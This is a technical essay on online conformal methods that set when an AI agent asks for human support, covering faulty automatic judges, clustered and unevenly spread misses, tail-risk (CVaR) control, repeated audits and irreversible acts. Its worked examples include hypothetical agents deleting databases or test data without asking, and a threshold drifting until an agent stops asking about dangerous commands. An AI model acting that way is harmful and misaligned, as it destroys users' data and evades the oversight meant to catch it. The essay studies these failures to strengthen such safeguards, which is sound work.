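An automatic judge is often the only affordable source of outcomes, and it makes mistakes. The one that rated the chatbot answers for Lee and colleagues agreed with people 91.7% of the time. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, work out what such mistakes do to the ordinary threshold update. Let $F$ be the number of false alarms, in which the judge reports an error that didn't happen, and $O$ the number of errors it overlooks. For scores between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

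$$\frac{1+\eta}{\eta T}+\frac{|F-O|}{T}+\frac{\max\{\alpha O,\ (1-\alpha)F\}}{T}.$$

The first term is the usual one. The second measures the imbalance between the two kinds of mistake, and the third accounts for the threshold drifting out of its range. If the judge is wrong in a fixed share of cases, the second and third terms don't shrink as the run goes on.

A judge that is equally likely to err on right and wrong outcomes still causes a bias, because right outcomes are more common and false alarms therefore outnumber overlooked errors. If each report is false with probability $p$, the true error rate settles at

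$$\frac{\alpha-p}{1-2p}.$$

With a 10% target and a 5% chance that a report is false, the true rate falls to 5.6%. If that chance is 8.3%, the same as that judge's rate of disagreement, the true rate falls to 2.0%. If it is 10% or more, the reported rate stays at or above the target however cautious the system becomes. This agrees with the image-classification test by Wang and colleagues, in which the sets grew larger as false reports became more common.

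A simple remedy for false reports is to ignore any that cannot be true. If the threshold is so cautious that the set contains every label, a reported miss must be false, and the system makes the correct update instead. This stops the drift but doesn't correct the imbalance between false alarms and overlooked errors while the threshold is in its normal range. A second remedy adds a term to compensate for suspected false reports, and its guarantee depends on how well the term does this. In the image test, both remedies brought coverage close to the 90% target and produced much smaller sets than the ordinary update.

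False reports affect missed support differently, because the system learns only about benefits. The following examples are new calculations for SOS with the target and exploration rate both set to 10%. If a judge overlooks half of all benefits regardless of score, the missed-support rate still settles at 10%, but the system learns more slowly. If the judge recognises every benefit above the threshold but only half of those below, the rate settles at 18%. This second pattern is plausible, since a judge may also fail to notice the benefits that a score fails to predict.

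False alarms mostly waste calls, and they can waste many when benefits are rare. Suppose support would help on 1% of rounds, all of them with high scores, and the judge wrongly reports a benefit after 1% of unhelpful calls. Nearly half of the apparent benefits are then false, and the false ones are spread across the low scores. To catch 90% of all apparent benefits, the system has to ask for support on about 80% of rounds. With an accurate judge, it would ask on about 11%. People should recheck the judge's verdicts on random low-scoring calls before using them to update the threshold, because a single reported benefit there moves the threshold as far as 80 ordinary ones.

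## What a long-run guarantee does not cover

Even with prompt and accurate feedback, a system can meet its missed-support target exactly and still fail the people who rely on it. The target limits only the average error rate over a run, not when the errors happen, who suffers from them or how much harm they do. Better procedures can reduce problems with timing, fairness between groups, severity and early stopping, but no procedure can deal with knock-on effects, faulty measurement or irreversible acts without assumptions or information from outside the run.

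### Errors can come in clusters

Suppose tests would help 1,000 of a hospital's patients in a year, and the diagnostic assistant has a 10% target for missed cases. It may miss 100 of them, and the average is the same whether those misses are spread across the year or all fall in one week. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a hospital whose contract caps the share of faulty answers at 5% and is checked continuously. A burst of errors in the first thousand answers breaches that contract, and later good answers can't undo the breach. Liang and colleagues likewise point out that a correct long-run average does not ensure reliability at any particular time.

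With full feedback and a constant step size, the threshold update does limit clusters. The telescoping sum works for any stretch of a run, so a stretch with $n$ beneficial rounds contains at most

$$\alpha n+\frac{1+\eta}{\eta}$$

misses. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, that is 31 misses in any 100 consecutive beneficial rounds. The longest possible unbroken streak is 23 misses, which take the threshold from the top of its range to the bottom, where the system asks about everything. With a step size of 0.005 the longest streak is 223, and with a step that has shrunk to 0.001 it is more than 1,100. An operator who worries about clusters should therefore keep the step fairly large and accept more swing in the threshold.

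Partial feedback weakens this protection because only random calls can lower the threshold. For example, SOS might run with a 10% target, a 10% exploration rate and a step size of 0.05. If the threshold starts just above 1 and every beneficial case scores 0, the system must find three beneficial cases through random calls before it asks about them regularly. It misses 27 on average before the third find, and 59 or more in about one run in twenty.

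Gui and colleagues showed that forcing the long-run average error rate closer to its target can make the chance of an error oscillate, even on stable data.

Some of the gap is unavoidable. Suppose an operator wants every case where support would help to have at most a 10% chance of going without it, and assumes nothing about the cases. Any case might be one of these, so the system has to ask for support with a probability of at least 90% on every round. Asking at random 90% of the time meets the target, and no score can let the system ask less often. To reduce the number of requests, the operator has to assume something about the cases. Liang and colleagues, for example, treat them as independent draws from a distribution that changes only occasionally.

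### One group can carry most of the errors

Of those 1,000 patients, suppose 900 speak the clinic's main language and 100 do not. The assistant misses 40 patients in the larger group and 60 in the smaller one. The overall rate is 10%, as intended, but it is 4.4% for the larger group and 60% for the smaller one. This could easily happen if the score relies on how patients describe their symptoms.

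The simplest remedy is to run a separate threshold for each group, which gives each group its own guarantee but slows learning. With the target and exploration rate both 10%, the missed-support rate would typically stray from its target by 3 percentage points in the larger group and 9 in the smaller one. Separate thresholds also fail when there are too many groups, and ten yes-or-no characteristics are enough to define 1,024 of them.

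Zecchin and Simeone (2024), in *Localized Adaptive Risk Control*, let the threshold vary smoothly with the input instead. Their method, L-ARC, adds a local correction $f_t(x)$ to a shared threshold $c_t$, so that similar cases have similar thresholds. Applied to missed support, with $m_t=1$ for a miss and $m_t=0$ for a useful call, the update after each beneficial round would be

$$c_{t+1}=c_t-\eta\,(m_t-\alpha),$$

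$$f_{t+1}(x)=(1-\eta\rho)\,f_t(x)-\eta\,(m_t-\alpha)\,k(x_t,x).$$

The kernel $k(x_t,x)$ measures how similar case $x$ is to the case that just occurred. It peaks at $\kappa$ for identical cases and falls towards zero with distance. The small constant $\rho$ makes old corrections fade. With a 10% target, a step size of 0.05 and $\kappa=1$, a miss lowers the threshold by 0.09 for an identical case and by 0.045 for an unrelated one.

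Zecchin and Simeone tested L-ARC on outlining polyps in images from five collections, with a target of missing 10% of the polyp pixels. They calibrated on 2,098 images and tested on 50 others from each collection. With a single threshold, the share of missed pixels ranged from 8% on the easiest collection to 32% on the hardest. L-ARC brought the collections' rates closer together and the overall rate closer to 10%, mainly by drawing larger outlines on the hardest collection. The outlines on the easier ones stayed about the same size.

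A second test suggests that hand-picked groups can be too crude. A transmitter had to choose radio beams for receivers in different places. Separate thresholds for near and far receivers still gave uneven service, while L-ARC gave adequate service across the whole area with fewer beams.

However, the local correction weakens the long-run guarantee. On an arbitrary sequence, Zecchin and Simeone bound the gap between the average loss and its target by a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ plus a constant term, $\kappa$ times the largest possible loss. In the polyp test, $\kappa$ and the largest possible loss were both 1, so the bound permitted any error rate, although the measured rate settled at the target during calibration. Setting $\kappa$ to 0.02 would limit the lasting gap to 2 percentage points but make the local part of each step 50 times smaller. L-ARC must also store every past input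 unless the operator accepts an approximation, and it needs feedback on every round.

No method can guarantee a controlled error rate for every possible input unless it makes further assumptions or gives uninformative predictions. Zecchin and Simeone cite earlier proofs that this limit holds even when the cases are independent draws from one population. An operator therefore has to decide which groups matter, or how alike two cases must be before one can influence the threshold for the other.

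### A typo counts as much as a lost database

A missed-support rate counts misses without weighing the harm they do. Suppose two programming agents each miss 100 of 1,000 rounds on which support would have helped, so both have a rate of 10%. The first agent's misses all leave typos in a comment, while the second agent's leave 99 typos and delete a customer database.

Rating the harm does not help much if the operator then averages the ratings. With a harm of 0.01 for a typo and 1 for the database, the average harm per round is 0.001 for the first agent and 0.002 for the second, so both agents would meet a limit of 0.005.

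An alternative is to limit the average of the worst losses, which financial regulators call conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). At level $\beta$, CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction $1-\beta$ of rounds. Over the worst 1%, or ten rounds, it is 0.01 for the first agent and 0.109 for the second. The level has to match the rarity of the disaster, because over the worst 15% of rounds the two values are much closer, at 0.007 and 0.013.

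The ordinary threshold update cannot control this quantity directly, because nobody knows during a run which rounds will end up among the worst. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, get round this with a formula that turns CVaR into an average. For losses $R_1,\dots,R_T$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta=\min_c\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\Big[c+\frac{\max(R_t-c,\,0)}{1-\beta}\Big].$$

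The best $c$ is the loss at which the worst share begins. For the second agent at $\beta=0.99$, $c=0.01$ and the formula gives $0.01+0.99/(0.01\times1000)=0.109$, as before.

The algorithm learns the threshold and the cut-off $c$ together. It updates the threshold by the usual rule, but with the expression in square brackets as the loss. After each round, it chooses the $c$ that minimizes the past total plus a penalty for being far from the middle of the range.

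Suppose the target is 0.1, $\beta$ is 0.85, the step size is 0.05 and $c$ is currently 0.05. A harmless round raises the threshold by 0.0025. A loss of 0.5 counts as 3.05 in the update and lowers the threshold by about 0.15. This is about seven times as far as it would fall if the operator were controlling the plain average.

Chen and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, CVaR exceeds its target by at most order $1/\sqrt T$ on any sequence, even one that reacts to the system. This margin shrinks more slowly than the one for the plain average, which is of order $1/T$. The constants in their CVaR bound also grow quickly with $\beta$. For the worst 15% of rounds, with a starting threshold of 0.5 and the same step size, the margin is about 0.16 after 10,000 rounds. For the worst 1%, reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 660 million rounds.

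The method did much better in tests than these margins. In one test, a filter removed toxic answers from a small language model, with a CVaR target of 0.1 for the worst 15% of rounds. CVaR stayed close to the target even as the researchers made the answers more toxic during the run. A fixed filter calibrated on the first 1,000 cases was far too strict. In the other test, the method adjusted how much of a portfolio to hold in shares between 1991 and 2025. Losses rose modestly above the target during the 2008 crisis and after the pandemic.

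The method needs the realised loss on every round. A system that learns about its solo errors only through random calls would have more difficulty, since at a 10% exploration rate it would detect a single disaster only one time in ten. No version for that case has been published, but nothing rules one out in principle. Disasters too rare to occur during a run are a more basic problem. If one round in 100,000 is catastrophic, about 90% of 10,000-round runs contain no example, and no procedure can learn the danger from such a run alone.

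### Checking every day and stopping early

A 5% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system may be acceptable for a single audit. But if an operator repeats the audit every month on fresh cases and stops at the first pass, an unsafe system has a 46% chance of passing within a year. Repeated checks weaken the theorem of Kiyani and colleagues in the same way, but they don't weaken the full-feedback bound or the repaired bound for adaptive streams, because those hold at every round.

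Khosravi and Huo prove a bound of this kind for the selective error rate of a system that releases some drafts and withholds others. An automatic verifier grades every draft, including those the system withholds. For each of 15 candidate thresholds, the method keeps a running record of the evidence that the threshold is safe, in the form of a gambler's stake. The stake starts at 1 and after $t$ rounds is

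$$E_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-b_s X_s),$$

where $b_s$ is the size of the bet. $X_s$ is $1-\alpha$ if the threshold would have released a wrong draft, $-\alpha$ if it would have released a right one, and 0 if it would have withheld the draft. Right drafts therefore increase the stake and wrong ones reduce it.

If a threshold is unsafe throughout, the bet is unfavourable, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches a level $K$ is at most $1/K$. Statisticians call such a stake an e-process. With a total failure probability of 5% and 15 thresholds, the method certifies a threshold once its stake reaches 494, and it uses the most permissive certified threshold.

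Gathering enough evidence to certify a threshold takes time, especially when the target is strict. Suppose the target is 20% and a threshold would release every draft, 10% of which are wrong. Under the published betting rule, each right draft multiplies the stake by about 1.03 and each wrong one by about 0.88, so certification takes around 430 drafts. With a 5% target and 2.5% of drafts wrong, it takes around 9,100.

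Khosravi and Huo tested the method on eight medical, legal, financial and other benchmarks and counted no breach of the limit in 480 streams. At one selected target per benchmark, it released between 29% and 72% of the outputs, while all five online methods they compared it with, including adaptive conformal inference, breached the limit in every run. When they arranged the cases in sixteen hostile orders, the method again had no breaches, but it released nothing in nine of them. This contradicts their summary that the method releases outputs in every setting.

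The guarantee requires several assumptions that SOS does not need. The model and its score may change only between rounds, and errors must become more likely as the threshold becomes more permissive. Conditions may also drift only a little before the method discards old certificates and starts again. This limit on drift is essential because Ville's inequality rules out certifying a threshold that was unsafe all along, but a threshold can be safe for 1,000 rounds, earn its certificate and then become dangerous. Even under these assumptions, the bound covers only the error rate up to the present, not what will happen if the operator lets the system continue.

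### Early mistakes that spoil later rounds

On its first round, a programming agent deletes the only copy of some test data, which it could have avoided by asking the user. Its work then fails on the next 90 rounds with or without support, so the benefit indicator is 0 on each of them. Support would help on nine later rounds, and the agent asks for it on all nine. The agent has missed one of the ten rounds where support would have helped, which exactly meets a 10% target even though that one mistake also ruined the 90 rounds after it.

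The indicator compares acting alone with asking on the current round only, so it ignores how later rounds would have gone if the agent had asked at the start. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues criticise the same kind of measure in reinforcement learning in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). They imagine a choice between two untried actions, the first leading to high reward forever and the second to low reward forever. An agent that picks the second does as well as possible from then on, so a measure that judges it only from its current position counts it as a success.

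This example also shows that the gap is partly unavoidable. Nothing distinguishes the two actions beforehand, so no method can guarantee a good outcome without prior knowledge, a way to start over or someone to ask.

Two recent methods assume some prior knowledge, in the form of a policy that the operator already knows to be safe. A policy here is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit how far a new policy $\pi$ may depart from the safe policy $\pi_0$. They cap the ratio of the two probabilities at some value $b$ and rescale:

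$$\pi_b(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \min\{\pi(a\mid x),\ b\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\}.$$

Suppose that on a certain kind of case the safe policy asks for support 90% of the time and the new policy 20% of the time.

| Cap | Asks | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 20% | 80% |

The method chooses the cap by reweighting past outcomes according to how much more or less often the capped policy would have taken each action. It starts from the most cautious cap and raises it, stopping before the estimated risk, with an allowance for the worst possible next outcome, exceeds the limit. Prinster and colleagues tested this in a simulation of biological molecule design, where some designs are impossible to make. More than 80% of proposals were soon infeasible without the cap, whereas with it the share of infeasible proposals followed the chosen limit. Fairly loose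 limits also led to slightly better designs, because the system wasted fewer attempts.

Their guarantee limits the expected risk, averaged over the data used to choose the cap. Suppose that nine times out of ten the data lead to a policy with a 5% risk, and the tenth time to one with a 55% risk. The average is 10%, which satisfies a 10% limit. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim to rule out such cases. They estimate the risk of every candidate policy and add a margin that covers the worst underestimate among them. The system then picks a candidate whose estimate plus margin is below the limit, or the safe policy if there is none.

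In tests on cancer diagnosis, share trading and safety questions, the method had the lowest risk of those compared. But the safety test used a fixed sequence of models, so the system's decisions could not affect its later data. The high-probability guarantee holds only as the number of rounds approaches infinity, and Guo and colleagues assume that every policy gives every action some chance of being chosen.

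Both methods account for how a system's earlier policies shaped the data it learns from, but they assume that the mix of incoming cases stays the same whatever the system does. The agent that deleted its test data breaks this assumption. An operator could treat a whole task as a single round, so that harm from an early step counts towards the task's result. This works for short tasks, but the probability ratios multiply from step to step. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the safe one to take each of 50 steps, the ratio for the whole task is about 9,100, and a few past tasks would dominate the estimate.

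### When the benefit indicator is wrong

A procedure controls whatever its benefit indicator measures. Suppose the operator counts support as helpful whenever it changes the output, and that in 1,000 cases support would change 200 outputs, turning 100 wrong answers right and 100 right answers wrong. With a 10% target, the system asks for support on 180 of those 200 cases and acts alone on the other 20.

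The reported missed-support rate is 10% whether the 20 misses help or hurt accuracy. Compared with getting support on those cases, the system ends up with 20 more correct answers if support would have introduced an error in every one, and 20 fewer if support would have corrected an error in every one.

Asking users may not solve this. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, users missed about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands. If asking counts as useful only when the user objects, those 86 are recorded as cases where asking would not have helped. The system can then skip asking about all of them without a recorded error, and the threshold may even shift so that the system stops asking about dangerous commands.

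Automatic verifiers can also miss errors. The hospital in Khosravi and Huo's example checks answers for wrong doses, harmful drug combinations and faulty citations. An answer can pass all three checks and still recommend the wrong treatment. Khosravi and Huo state that their guarantee holds only relative to the verifier and that other harms need separate safeguards.

No analysis of the log can reveal such a fault, because the log would look the same if the indicator were correct. The operator needs a more trustworthy source for at least some cases, such as a panel of specialists or the patient's eventual outcome. If specialists recheck 200 randomly chosen verdicts and disagree with none, the rate of disagreement is at most about 1.5% with 95% confidence. The sample should include low-scoring cases from random calls. The result still depends on how accurate the specialists are.

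### Acts that nobody can undo

The threshold becomes more cautious only after a beneficial case scores below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and a new kind of command, which scores 0.20, destroys a database whenever the agent runs it without asking. With full feedback, a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, the agent destroys seven databases before the threshold drops below 0.20. In SOS, a single random call lowers the threshold to 0.10, but at a 10% exploration rate the agent destroys nine databases on average before that call.

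A low average error rate is also the wrong goal when even one failure would be impossible to recover from. An agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per round has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe over 1,000 rounds. To keep the total chance small, the chance per round has to shrink as the run gets longer.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that an agent cannot, in general, avoid catastrophe while consulting a mentor less and less often. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help goes to zero, there are situations in which the chance of catastrophe goes to one, even though the mentor would have avoided it with certainty. This holds even if the cases are independent draws and what is safe in one case is nearly safe in similar ones.

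The proof divides the possible cases into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about the others by asking about one. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent never asks about at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries a danger of at most 1 in 20,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of getting through the run safely is around 1 in 80,000.

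The agent can avoid catastrophe if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. It mostly follows the rule it has learned, but asks the mentor whenever a case is too far from every earlier case in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. Both the extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of rounds with a question go to zero. Plaut and colleagues later extended this to agents that must also perform well in a world where some mistakes are permanent. They compare the agent's whole run with the one the mentor would have had from the same starting point, so early damage counts in full.

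These results show what is possible, but the rates are slow. In the 2024 analysis, the system asks on the order of $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ questions in $T$ rounds when $n$ numbers describe each case. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds would require about 100,000 questions with one number per case and about 720,000 with ten.

For now, it is safer to exclude irreversible acts from the adaptive threshold and have the agent always ask about them. If they make up 2% of rounds, this raises the support rate by at most 2 percentage points. Someone still has to list those acts in advance, and the agent may find one that is not on the list.
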